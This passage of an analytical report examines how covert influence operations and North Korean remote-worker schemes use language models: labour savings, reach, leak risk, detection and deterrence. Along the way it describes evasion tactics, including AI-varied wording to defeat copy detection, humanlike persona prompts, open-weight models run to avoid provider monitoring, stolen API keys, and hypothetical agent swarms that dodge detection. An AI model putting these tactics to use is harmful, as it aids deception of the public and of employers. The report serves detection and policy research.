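| Bangladeshi fake news | One person | Unknown | Unknown | None found | Three | Good on staff, weak on accounts |
| Cell that Nisos infiltrated | Up to 22 operators | 76 job offers | 3.5 offers in nine months | North Korea | Does not apply | Good, but one cell |
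| "Jo" | One operator | 3 jobs | 3 | North Korea | Does not apply | Good, but one person |
| Operator whom Mandiant found | One operator | At least 12 personas | 12 | North Korea | Does not apply | Fair: personas, not jobs |

The Chinese police programme is the most useful influence case because its status reports mention both staff and accounts. "Thousands" of accounts means fewer than 10,000, so 300 operators would have had an average of at most 33 each. If five provinces had teams of that size, the average would be below seven accounts per operator. The programme used AI for translation and writing, yet its operators may have run no more accounts each than the Internet Research Agency required of its staff in 2014. Officials may have inflated the staff numbers to impress their superiors, though they had the same reason to inflate the number of accounts.

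### Why the ratios are weak evidence

One person used 29 Claude accounts in the Bangladeshi operation, so counting logins would overstate its staff. The operator's program requested headlines and stories in batches of 15 headlines and three stories. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is about 100 batches, or an average of three or four per account. Counting logins can also understate staff when colleagues share access. The people linked to the exiled People's Mojahedin worked through a shared AI agent, and at least four of them had jobs at the group's media outlets.

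A social media account isn't necessarily a persona either. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) describes more than 300 channels and accounts that posted or promoted commentary by AI-generated presenters or deepfakes of public figures. One invented presenter appeared on 154 channels, which could count as 154 personas or as one. Some accounts never become active. S2T, the surveillance vendor that profiled social media users in Iran and the Gulf, had prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts, but Anthropic found no sign that it had used them.

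Platforms also keep removing accounts. If an operator registers 20 a day and each lasts five days, 100 are active at any time, but an investigator who counts all those registered over a month will find 600. According to the Chinese status reports, platforms removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

One person could also run many accounts before language models, as with the bots in Malaysia's 2018 election. The use of 1,000 accounts is therefore not evidence that AI saved labour, unless the accounts did something that previously required a person.

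AI providers choose which cases to publish. Suppose 95 operators run ten personas each and five run 300 each. The average is about 25, but if a provider writes up only the five most striking cases, readers will think it is 300.

### Reposting, conversation and paid work

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) propose a four-level scale that makes these cases easier to compare. At the first level, people use a model to write or translate. At the second, accounts have distinct identities, but people still direct them. At the third, agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision. At the fourth, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

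The Kenyan user who ordered tweets in batches of 50 was at the first level. The network in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) falls between the second and third, because a person set each persona's politics and Claude then chose its reactions. None of the published cases clearly reaches the fourth level.

How many personas one person can run depends on what each persona has to do. At the Internet Research Agency, running 16 accounts in a 12-hour shift left 45 minutes for each. If one person had run BBS's 1,000 accounts in an eight-hour day, each would have had 29 seconds, enough to approve a "like" but not to follow an argument and answer it. Jo had about five hours a day for each of his three jobs even if he worked 16 hours, and he spent some of that time looking for more work.

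Every fake account in a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian guru arrested in Argentina, had to post 20 times a day, according to instructions OpenAI found. At 15 posts an hour, the midpoint of Musser's range, a writer would need 80 minutes per account and could run six in an eight-hour shift. If one reviewer with a model can do the work of 4.5 writers, as in the worked example based on his figures, that reviewer could run 27 accounts in the same shift, while a script that reposted the same message 20 times could run thousands.

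Conversations are harder to automate because a persona's replies have to be consistent with what it said before. The People's Mojahedin operation partly solved this with memory files that its agent kept between sessions. A job adds deadlines and live meetings, and an operator can attend only one meeting at a time. If each employer expects two hours of meetings within the same eight-hour day, an operator can hold at most four jobs, even if a model does all the programming and the meetings never clash. The North Korean cell that hired "callers" to speak to clients got around this limit by using more people.

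### How much labour a model can save

Suppose a model makes a share *p* of an operation's labour *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. To produce the same output, the operation then needs the following fraction of its old headcount:

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*.

Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much one faster component speeds up a whole machine. If *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 10, an operation with 100 people would need only 28, with 20 doing the unchanged work and eight doing the rest. It would still need at least 20 people however good the model became. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *s* for a covert operation.

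| Share of labour the model speeds up | People needed if twice as fast | People needed if ten times as fast | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75 | 55 | 50 |
| 80% | 60 | 28 | 20 |
| 95% | 53 | 15 | 5 |

Once a model is ten times as fast as a person, making it even faster saves little more labour. With *p* at 80 percent, even an infinitely fast model would save only eight more people, while raising *p* to 95 percent would save about 13. An agent that can take over a new task, such as deciding which posts to answer, therefore saves more labour than a model that only writes faster.

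The speed-up may also be much smaller than ten. Musser cites a study in which professionals finished tasks in 37 percent less time, a speed-up of 1.6. Another study, on programming, implies a speed-up of 4.26. With *p* at 80 percent, an operation of 100 people would still need 70 with the first speed-up and 39 with the second. Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so the speed-ups are probably higher now.

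The formula can also be used to check the reported ratios. If an employee could run 16 accounts without a model, reducing the labour to 28 percent would allow 57 accounts, and the limit would be 80. To run 300 accounts of the same kind, a model would have to do at least 95 percent of the work, and for 1,000 accounts, more than 98 percent. More likely, many of the accounts in these large networks do much less than the Internet Research Agency expected of its own accounts.

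A state can produce up to 3.6 times as much if it keeps all 100 people and can move them to whatever work is delaying the rest.

People are not really interchangeable, though, and the formula assumes that they are. A linguist might do 1 percent of an operation's work, so the formula would show almost no saving from replacing them, but the operation might be impossible without one. The formula also leaves out the work that models create, such as checking invented passwords or replacing banned accounts. If this work takes five people, the total rises from 28 to 33.

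### Work that people still do

Someone still has to decide what an operation is for. The coordinator in Bangui had done most of the planning before prompting Claude, and the Kenyan user chose the political message before asking for tweets. OpenAI describes a user, probably Russian, who wrote articles about Africa with ChatGPT and pasted in a manager's instructions and detailed edits. But directing an operation takes few people, because an operator can reuse one briefing hundreds of times.

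Identities and bank accounts are harder to replace. A model can invent a customer, but a bank may ask for a real person's documents. North Korean teams still get identities and bank accounts from facilitators, according to IC3. Influence operators can buy ready-made social media accounts. A Facebook page called "Farmtown5" was renamed "Kenya Watchtower" and published the Russian user's material, which suggested to OpenAI that the operation had acquired the page from an unrelated supplier.

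Someone also has to buy hardware, connect it and replace broken devices. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus describes Doublespeed, a start-up that advertises control of thousands of social media accounts through physical devices, so that the activity looks human. Looking after such devices need not take a large staff, since Christina Chapman had more than 90 laptops in her home.

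AI can already replace the face in a recorded video, as the invented presenters show. Live contact is harder, so North Korean teams hire stand-ins for interviews. Intimidation can require people too. The Chinese status reports describe operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and plain-clothes officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

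Operators can skip reviewing the model's work if they are willing to accept mistakes. OpenAI found an article on a Ghanaian news site in which someone had removed the dashes, apparently to hide that ChatGPT had written it, and left the sentences garbled. The People's Mojahedin operation was more careful and had correctors, managers and a committee that approved material. How much review an operation needs depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do. A content farm can keep running after it publishes nonsense, but a spy might lose an informant over one bad message.

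Building an audience may also take people on the ground. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The team would have recruited local agents and organised large events. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone carried out this work, but the proposal shows that someone with access to a chatbot still expected to need people.

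Facilitators do much of the remaining work, so a state can cut its own trained staff without reducing the number of people involved. A facilitator who plugs in laptops needs little training but still has to keep the work secret.

### Which operations reached an audience

Most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement. In several cases, the company banned the accounts before the operation could build an audience, so some operations might have done better with more time.

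The widest real reach came through state media. The radio operation in Bangui reached Category Four without any known network of fake accounts, while BBS's 1,000 accounts reached only Category Two. Having a broadcaster doesn't guarantee success, though. The People's Mojahedin had television, satellite and shortwave radio, but Anthropic found no spread beyond the group's own outlets and supporting accounts. It put the operation in Category Two.

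One of Rybar's users had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. The accounts' existing audiences explain most of the difference, but may not explain all of it, because the views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and the followers by about 730.

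The Chinese police unit did badly despite its manpower. It recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3 percent, got more than 300 shares or comments. In the campaign against Takaichi, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

Two other operations in the same OpenAI report reached the low end of Category Four through news sites. The campaign for Rudnev got articles into regional outlets in Argentina, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The Russian user's articles appeared on African news sites, many under the name of Manuel Godsin, a supposed academic with a Norwegian doctorate. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. Both operations needed someone at a real outlet to accept their articles. The Category Four rating reflects publication in those outlets and is not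 evidence that many people read the articles.

Covert campaigns also had poor reach before AI. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency may have had other aims, such as spreading distrust, which those measures would miss.

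The invented presenters are the best counterexample, because they show that AI personas can find an audience without a state broadcaster. Their channels attracted views and subscribers, and some viewers asked them questions even though most of the YouTube videos were labeled as using AI. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that the channels were connected, and some of the channels may exist only to earn advertising money.

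### Whether swarms of agents would remove these limits

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI agents could overcome the limits of campaigns run by people. They define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have persistent identities, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt in real time and can work across platforms with little human oversight. With such a swarm, one adversary could run thousands of personas. The agents could find receptive communities, vary their behaviour to avoid detection and stay active around the clock.

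They also expect swarms to improve by testing many versions of a message and spreading whichever works best. This would automate much of what managers and analysts do. It would also help an operation build an audience, which the known cases have mostly failed to do.

However, experiments need an existing audience. Suppose one version of a post gets a response from 1 percent of viewers and another from 1.5 percent. By the usual statistical standards, an agent would need about 7,700 views of each version to detect the difference reliably. If each post gets 57 views, like the least popular Rybar tweet, the agent would need about 136 posts per version. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge this by making the experiments conditional on sufficient signals. Swarms may therefore do more for operations that already have followers than for new ones.

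The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that cheaper content matters much. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they describe distribution as the main bottleneck for influence operations. They had already argued in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that AI lowers costs for people who spread disinformation but gives them no new capabilities. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay found that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI in the 2024 elections.

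These arguments fit the reach of most known operations, but the elections took place before agents could do as much as they can now. Models can also give a recruiter a new ability, such as speaking to informants in Arabic, as well as lower costs. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests how readily models produce propaganda, argues the opposite about past influence operations, saying that the cost and slowness of writing by hand held them back.

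The two views are compatible because writing limited how much the Internet Research Agency could produce with a given staff, while distribution limited what that output achieved. Removing the first limit makes an operation larger or cheaper to run, but it does not ensure that anyone reads the posts.

An operator can also buy distribution. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India for *Generative Propaganda*, which has the same title as the analysis of DC Weekly. They found that political campaigns could get around limits on distribution by hiring influencers, paying content farms or messaging voters directly. In India, where labour is cheap, operators kept paying people to post and used AI to vary the wording so that the posts looked independent. A state with money but few trained staff could do the same, although what it buys may be of poor quality. One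 client hired accounts to comment on her behalf, then discovered that they had previously posted for the party she opposed.

By October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues had seen no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expected mixed teams to come first, with AI supplying volume and translation and people providing strategy, local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts. They also noted that models perform worse in many African languages, which would make local staff more valuable there. Small models running on ordinary computers can already write political messages cheaply, but that does not show what a whole campaign would cost.

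Simulations cannot settle the question yet. *IO Factory* (2026) models AI-run campaigns under controlled conditions and leaves claims about the real world to later validation. The most convincing evidence for the swarm argument would be an operation run by only a few people that started with no followers, did not pay for distribution and still attracted a large audience of real people. The channels with invented presenters might be an example, but nobody knows how many people run them.

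## Detecting operations that employ fewer people

Investigators learn about covert operations from the people inside them and from the traces that accounts, servers and documents leave. A state that uses a language model instead of staff has fewer people who might talk, but it may leave just as many traces, because one person running many personas tends to reuse the same server, forger or instructions.

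### People who talk

Global Voices' *Russian ‘Troll Factory’ Agrees to Compensate Former Employee* (2015) notes that reporters writing about Russian troll factories often relied on current and former employees. The best known is Ludmila Savchuk, a journalist who took a job at the Internet Research Agency hoping to expose it. In 2015 she leaked documents and videos to a Russian news outlet, according to WHYY's *Meet the activist who uncovered the Russian troll factory*. An organisation that needs hundreds of writers has to hire strangers, and one of them may be a reporter. That risk is smaller for a service that needs only ten people, because it can choose people it already knows.

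Savchuk's disclosures did not stop the agency. In DW's *Russian troll farm insider opens up* (2018), she says the media had named three of its leading figures in 2014, before the agency hired her. Its American department nevertheless reached its peak size in 2016.

Leaked files can reveal more than any one employee knows. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a national security researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. (He is not the Goldstein who co-wrote the 2023 forecast about automated influence operations.) The documents describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles and uses the DeepSeek model to run personas tailored to individual targets. They include files on 2,000 American public figures, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*.

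The Chinese state's role is less clear. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and researchers who read the files say the company has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. But Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. GoLaxy denied the allegations. After the New York Times asked it for comment, a section on government relationships disappeared from its website. Goldstein and Benson published an archive of the files, *The GoLaxy Documents*, which other researchers can examine.

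GoLaxy reportedly had nearly 1,000 employees, so a company that sells AI personas can still have many people who might leak information. The Record does not report how many of them worked on personas. It is also unclear who released the files. The company's size made a leak more likely if an employee released them, but an outsider could have copied the same files from a badly protected computer at a firm of ten.

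Small teams also keep incriminating records. CryptoSlate's *ZachXBT exposes North Korean IT workers operating 30 fake identities* describes a team that kept expense sheets listing AI subscriptions, along with scripts and meeting schedules for each persona.

### How the number of people affects leaks

If each person independently has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing an operation in a given year, a team of 400 has about a 13 percent chance of staying secret for the year, and a team of ten about 95 percent. The 0.5 percent figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured the rate for covert operators.

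The best-known attempt to estimate such a rate comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which set out to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. If *N* people know a secret, the chance *L* that it has come out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Here *φ* is the expected number of leaks per year. Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He then solved for a lower bound on *p* in each case.

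| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Lowest yearly chance per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, a US surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

Even the highest of these rates is only about a twentieth of the illustrative 0.5 percent. At the highest rate, 400 people would have a 91 percent chance of keeping a secret for a year, and ten people would have a 99.8 percent chance. Cutting staff would then prevent few leaks, because leaks would already be rare.

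But Grimes deliberately counted far more people than probably knew each secret. His figure for PRISM is the entire staff of the National Security Agency. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 30 people knew, Grimes's method gives a yearly chance of a leak of 0.4 percent per person, close to the illustrative rate. The estimate can therefore change a thousandfold depending on the headcount, which outsiders don't know.

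The formula also caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63 percent, however many people know, because *φ* is a probability and can't exceed one. With 400 people and a rate of 0.5 percent, it gives a 42 percent chance of secrecy after a year, while multiplying together each person's chance of keeping the secret gives 13 percent. The two methods almost agree when leaks are rare.

### Objections to Grimes's model

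Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out. Successfully kept secrets can't appear in such a sample, so the true leak rate might be lower. Hagen also points out that a leak does not always expose a secret. Several insiders had described the National Security Agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but Snowden brought proof. Likewise, an employee's account of a covert operation may not expose it without documents.

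Another objection is that the chances of a leak may not be independent across years or people. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) argues that someone who has kept a secret for years is more likely to keep it next year, and that bosses can frighten several subordinates into silence at once. A single event could also push many employees towards leaking in the same year. The person who leaked files from Vulkan, a Russian contractor, acted out of anger at the invasion of Ukraine, according to a Guardian story quoted in *‘Vulkan files’ leak reveals Putin’s global and domestic cyberwarfare tactics* (Dissent, 2023).

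Suppose, for example, that each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in nine years out of ten and a 4.1 percent chance in the tenth, when something angers the whole staff. The average is still 0.5 percent. But in a year picked at random, a team of 400 has a 60 percent chance of keeping the secret instead of 13 percent, because most of the leaks fall in the bad year. For a team of ten, the chance barely changes, from 95 to 96 percent. The small team is still safer, but its advantage falls from 82 percentage points to 36.

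The model is even less informative about small groups. Robbins notes that none of Grimes's cases involved 10 or 20 people. Ross calculates that at the lowest rate, a group of 100 would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure, which is implausible as a forecast.

In Grimes's curves for shrinking groups, the chance that the secret has already come out falls over time, which is impossible. nmrqip (2016) identified the mistake in a reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. The mistake does not affect groups of fixed size. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) avoids it by adding up the risk over time.

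A covert operation that dismisses staff risks leaks, because the people it dismisses still know the secret. If an office of 400 keeps ten people, the other 390 can reveal it, and some of them have just lost their jobs. An operation that needed only ten people from the start does not have this problem.

### Clues that language models weaken

Investigators used to detect many networks by their copied text. During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, Chinese accounts were easy to spot because they repeated identical lines and reused stock photographs. A language model can write the same message in hundreds of ways, so searching for matching sentences now finds less. Such searches still catch operators who don't vary their text, such as those behind the pro-Russian network CopyCop.

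Poor language is also a weaker clue than it used to be. In its July 2026 alert on North Korean workers, IC3 lists unnatural phrases and translation errors among the warning signs, but adds that applicants may use language models to produce convincing profiles and messages. Fluent writing is therefore no reason to trust an applicant, and clumsy writing is still only weak evidence against one, since many honest applicants write in a second language.

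The alert also tells employers to look for signs that several people share one account, such as a contact who seems to change with the time of day. If one operator uses a model to write every message, the writing style can stay the same all day. North Korean teams that hire stand-ins for interviews will still show signs of sharing, because the person on camera is not the one who does the work.

Accounts that share an internet address or identity document should become more common when one person runs many accounts. IC3 advises job platforms to look for such accounts. It also lists unnaturally high working hours as a sign, though these could come from software running continuously as easily as from a team working in shifts.

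### Whether people and software can spot AI personas

If the old mistakes disappear, investigators might try to recognise the model's writing. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then decide which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36 percent of the time without that instruction. Covert operators routinely write such instructions, so the 73 percent figure is the relevant one. But the chats lasted only five minutes, and a persona that posts for months gives observers much more evidence.

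Practice with language models helps people recognize AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), experienced users judged whether 300 articles were AI-generated, and the majority verdict of five such users was wrong only once. But a typical social media comment is much shorter than an article, and few platforms could afford five expert readers for each account.

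Software is cheaper but makes more mistakes on short texts. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared human replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit with replies by nine open-weight models. A classifier told them apart with 70 to 80 percent accuracy, and emotional tone was one of the clearest differences.

Software that correctly classifies 80 percent of AI personas and 80 percent of real people would not be accurate enough to ban accounts. On a platform with 10,000 accounts, 200 of them AI personas, it would flag 160 of the personas and 1,960 real people, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be genuine. Checking many posts from each account would help, but only if the software didn't make the same mistake every time.

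All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so today's personas may be harder to recognise. Even a perfect detector of AI text would not identify covert operations, because ordinary people also use models to translate and polish what they write. Investigators would still have to show who ran an account and that the operator was hiding a sponsor.

### Shared servers and publication times

Hosting and timing exposed the French advertising agency LKM, which wrote articles for about 70 supposedly independent news sites. Anthropic found that the sites all ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, and used this to tie them to one operator's account. Setting up 70 sites together saves labour, but it also lets an investigator who finds the common link identify the whole network.

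On 11 September 2025, LKM's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operators had used the model to adjust the tone for different regions, which removed some of the evidence of copying, but the timing was still suspicious. If three editors independently chose a random minute of the day to publish, the chance that all three would publish within three minutes of each other would be about one in 77,000.

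Many real newsrooms, however, post the same news agency story as soon as it arrives, so a single burst of similar articles proves little. The burst was more convincing here because the sites also shared hosting, carried bylines for journalists who did not exist, and were promoted by the same network of fake accounts. Hosting is a more durable clue than timing because an operator can change publication times more easily than move 70 websites.

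North Korean personas leave similar links. Group-IB, a security firm, connected invented software developers through overlapping code repositories, email accounts and websites. The activity it tracked ran from at least 2021 to March 2026. In the case that CryptoSlate describes, a cryptocurrency address that the team used for payments linked the team to a $680,000 theft in June 2025 from Favrr, a company whose chief technology officer turned out to be a North Korean IT worker.

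### Working hours and reused documents

In 2026, the security firm Huntress investigated five people it considered likely North Korean workers, and its *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* (2026) gives the evidence in unusual detail. Three of the five worked for an Australian healthcare company that already had suspicions about them. Huntress examined six months of logs and found that less than half of each person's activity fell within expected business hours. For all three, activity peaked at midnight Coordinated Universal Time, 9 a.m. in North Korea.

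The peak fits a North Korean working day, but Huntress acknowledges that it also falls within business hours in Australia and China. The employees claimed to be Chinese, so the peak alone could not show that they were lying. Their use of a private network service and other connections associated with earlier North Korean cases made it more likely that they were North Korean.

Their documents were stronger evidence of fraud. Two of the employees had supplied passports issued one day apart in the same city. Their identity cards came from the same police station and had the same validity dates, and both supposedly lived on the same street. The photographs were taken with the same model of phone, and the two passport pictures were taken eight minutes apart. Both employees had apparently submitted a photograph of the back of the same identity card, with the same damage. Their electricity bills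 contained the non-words "dlutter" and "hassic" and links to a power company in Arizona.

These mistakes suggest that one person prepared both sets of documents. Using one forger for several personas saves labour, but an employer who compares their files can expose them all at once. A language model could have written flawless job applications for both employees, but this would not have fixed the damaged card.

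In August, Huntress examined a newly issued laptop at another company. Its logs showed that within hours of the laptop joining a home network, someone had connected it to a remote-control device. The employee had also downloaded an altered photograph of somebody else and, according to the employer, refused to show the room they were in.

Huntress then searched other customers' computers for the same hardware and found the sales and marketing employee who had started 13 days earlier. The employer had not reported any suspicion. The employee's documents used the name and date of birth of a real person, but that person's police photograph was online and showed a different face. Searching for shared hardware does not depend on how many people run the operation, so it should work as long as facilitators keep buying the same devices.

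Huntress calls these people likely North Korean workers because their tools and behaviour match earlier cases. This evidence does not by itself establish that the North Korean state employed them, because a freelancer secretly sharing a job could show some of the same signs.

### What AI providers can catch

Operators who use models in place of colleagues leave more evidence with providers. A manager can brief staff in a meeting that leaves no record outside the office, but has to give a model written instructions. Anthropic found political doctrine that operators had reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In the Iranian cases, it combined what users wrote about their jobs with account data, official branding in document footers and public information about the people involved. Providers can learn from such logs who is giving the orders and what they want.

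Sometimes a provider can ban an operation's accounts before the operation has built an audience, as Anthropic did in several cases. Anthropic also passes technical clues to platforms and other companies, which can look for accounts Anthropic can't see.

An operation caught before it finds an audience can still have been caught late. Anthropic describes the LKM network as caught early, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least two and a half months after the articles that appeared within three minutes of each other. The radio operation in Bangui was already broadcasting every day when Anthropic found it through a tip from outside researchers.

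Someone whose account is banned can also return under a new one. Anthropic expects whoever ran the 29 accounts in the Bangladeshi operation to try again. It has built detection around their habits, such as sending requests in fixed batches, which may identify them under a new name. Stolen access makes operators harder to identify. In one criminal hacking case, attackers used a victim's key to an AI service for about three weeks, so their activity would have appeared under the victim's account.

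Outsiders can't tell how well provider monitoring works. Anthropic publishes cases it caught, but not how many operations it missed or how many innocent customers it investigated or banned by mistake. Without those figures, outsiders can't estimate the chance of detection in Musser's cost model.

Operators who run open-weight models on their own machines, as CopyCop's operators and some Chinese police teams apparently do, avoid this monitoring. GoLaxy may do the same, since it reportedly uses DeepSeek, whose models can be downloaded or used online. If GoLaxy runs them privately, no outside company can read its prompts, and investigators have to rely on leaks and the traces its personas leave on the platforms.

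## Deterring operations that employ fewer people

Deterrence is the attempt to persuade somebody not to act by changing what they expect to gain or lose. Deterrence by punishment threatens them with a penalty, such as a prison sentence or a frozen bank account. Deterrence by denial makes the act less likely to succeed, for example by checking job applicants so thoroughly that a fake one rarely gets hired.

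A sponsor who weighs gains against costs will go ahead with an operation if

*sB* > *C* + *qF*.

Here *B* is the value of a successful operation, *s* is the chance that the operation succeeds, *C* is the cost of running it, *q* is the chance of punishment and *F* is the size of the penalty. Denial lowers *s* or raises *C*, while punishment raises *q* or *F*.

Suppose an operation costs $400,000 to run and has a 50 percent chance of success, which would be worth $1 million to its sponsor. The sponsor also faces a 20 percent chance of a $600,000 penalty. The expected cost of $520,000 exceeds the expected gain of $500,000, so the sponsor doesn't proceed. If a language model cuts the running cost to $150,000, the expected cost falls to $270,000. The penalty would then have to exceed $1.75 million to deter the sponsor.

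Governments have mostly aimed both kinds of deterrence at people they could identify. They have frozen individuals' property, sent workers home and charged named staff, as US prosecutors did with the Internet Research Agency. Denial has often meant refusing a work permit or catching an applicant lying in an interview. North Korea's IT workers are the best test of these measures because governments have tried nearly all of the measures against them.

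### The order to send workers home

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, adopted on 22 December 2017, gave member states 24 months to send home all North Koreans earning income on their territory, along with the officials who monitor them. It exempted nationals of the host country and people protected from return by refugee or other law. States had to report on their progress and, if they had returned fewer than half of the workers in the first year, explain why. The order itself set no penalty for missing the deadline.

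The number of countries with North Korean IT teams has probably fallen since then. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team attributes this partly to the deadline, and also to workers going home during and after the pandemic and to North Korea's growing ability to run the scheme from its own territory. One government on the monitoring team reported that North Korea was still adding IT teams.

China has complied only in part. In 2024 it sent home groups of up to a few hundred workers each, including some IT workers. But that year a member of the monitoring team also gave China details of four IT delegations, and China did not indicate that it had acted on them. CSIS does mention a North Korean worker whom China detained for trying to steal military technology. In early 2025, Russian employers, including a Moscow college that wanted about 100 IT workers, were planning to hire more North Koreans.

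The order also does nothing about operators who never leave. An operator in Pyongyang who controls a laptop in Texas is already home.

### Searches, charges and sanctions

In June 2025 the United States announced its largest set of actions against the scheme up to that point. The Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions* lists searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states, including eight farms searched the previous October. Investigators seized about 200 computers, 21 websites and 29 financial accounts, but the accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars.

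Prosecutors named 14 people: two Americans, six Chinese, two Taiwanese and four North Koreans. The Americans, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months in April 2026, according to HR Dive. The other 12 were still at large when the charges became public, including the North Koreans, who were accused of stealing more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two employers. After more guilty pleas that November, an FBI official quoted by the US Justice Department promised to find North Korea's helpers "no matter who or where you are". This threat is credible to helpers in the United States but not to people working from North Korea.

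The Wangs and four other American facilitators received at least $696,000 between 2021 and October 2024, or $116,000 each if they shared it equally. If a facilitator would pay $50,000 to avoid each year in prison, a sentence of 100 months, the average of the Wangs' two sentences, is equivalent to losing about $417,000. The work would then stop being worthwhile once the chance of conviction exceeded 28 percent.

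Nobody knows how likely facilitators are to be caught, but they can operate for years. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse two Americans of hosting laptops from 2019 to 2026. Some facilitators may not weigh the risk at all. The FBI says that North Korean teams look for Americans in financial trouble, and that some helpers don't know whom they are working for.

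The searches seem to have changed how the teams operate. The FBI says they now use more laptop farms with fewer laptops in each, so that one search does less damage, and the published seizures are consistent with this.

| Date of search | Sites | Devices seized | Devices per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 (Christina Chapman's home) | 1 | More than 90 | More than 90 |
| October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 | About 9 |
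| June 2025 | 21 | About 137 | 6.5 |
| September 2026 | More than 40 | 187 | Under 5 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because some include remote-control devices as well as laptops, and Chapman's farm was probably unusually large. Still, at the 2026 average, investigators would need about 20 searches to seize as many laptops as they found in her home.

Spreading the laptops across more farms doesn't reduce the average loss. If each facilitator has a 5 percent chance of arrest in a given year, a team with one large farm has a 5 percent chance of losing everything. A team with 20 small farms has a 64 percent chance of losing at least one farm, but its average loss is still 5 percent of its laptops. It avoids losing everything at once, but has to recruit 20 facilitators instead of one, and any of them might talk. Enforcement has therefore increased the number of people North Korea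 needs, even as language models reduce the work its operators have to do.

The sanctions of March 2026 also mostly targeted helpers. The US Treasury Department named six people and two companies in North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain. Only one of the six led a team of IT workers. The others converted currency, opened bank accounts, handled payments or arranged freelance contracts. The sanctions freeze any property these people have in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them. A foreign bank that knowingly handles large transactions for them can lose access to US banks.

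The Record notes that several of the people sanctioned had financial ties to Kim Se Un. The United States had already sanctioned him in July 2025 for his part in the scheme. One associate probably let Kim open accounts in the associate's name. The 2025 sanctions may have made Kim more dependent on other people's identities, but they did not create the arrangement, since he was already working with one of the helpers in 2022.

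The alert of July 2026 relied on denial. The eleven governments that issued it, which the law firm Baker McKenzie lists, also run the monitoring team. None of them governs a country where the team has located IT workers, so they cannot send those workers home themselves. Instead they asked employment platforms to check identity documents more strictly and hold interviews in person. They also warned that paying a North Korean worker may be illegal. Baker McKenzie adds that companies can be liable even if they didn't know whom they had hired.

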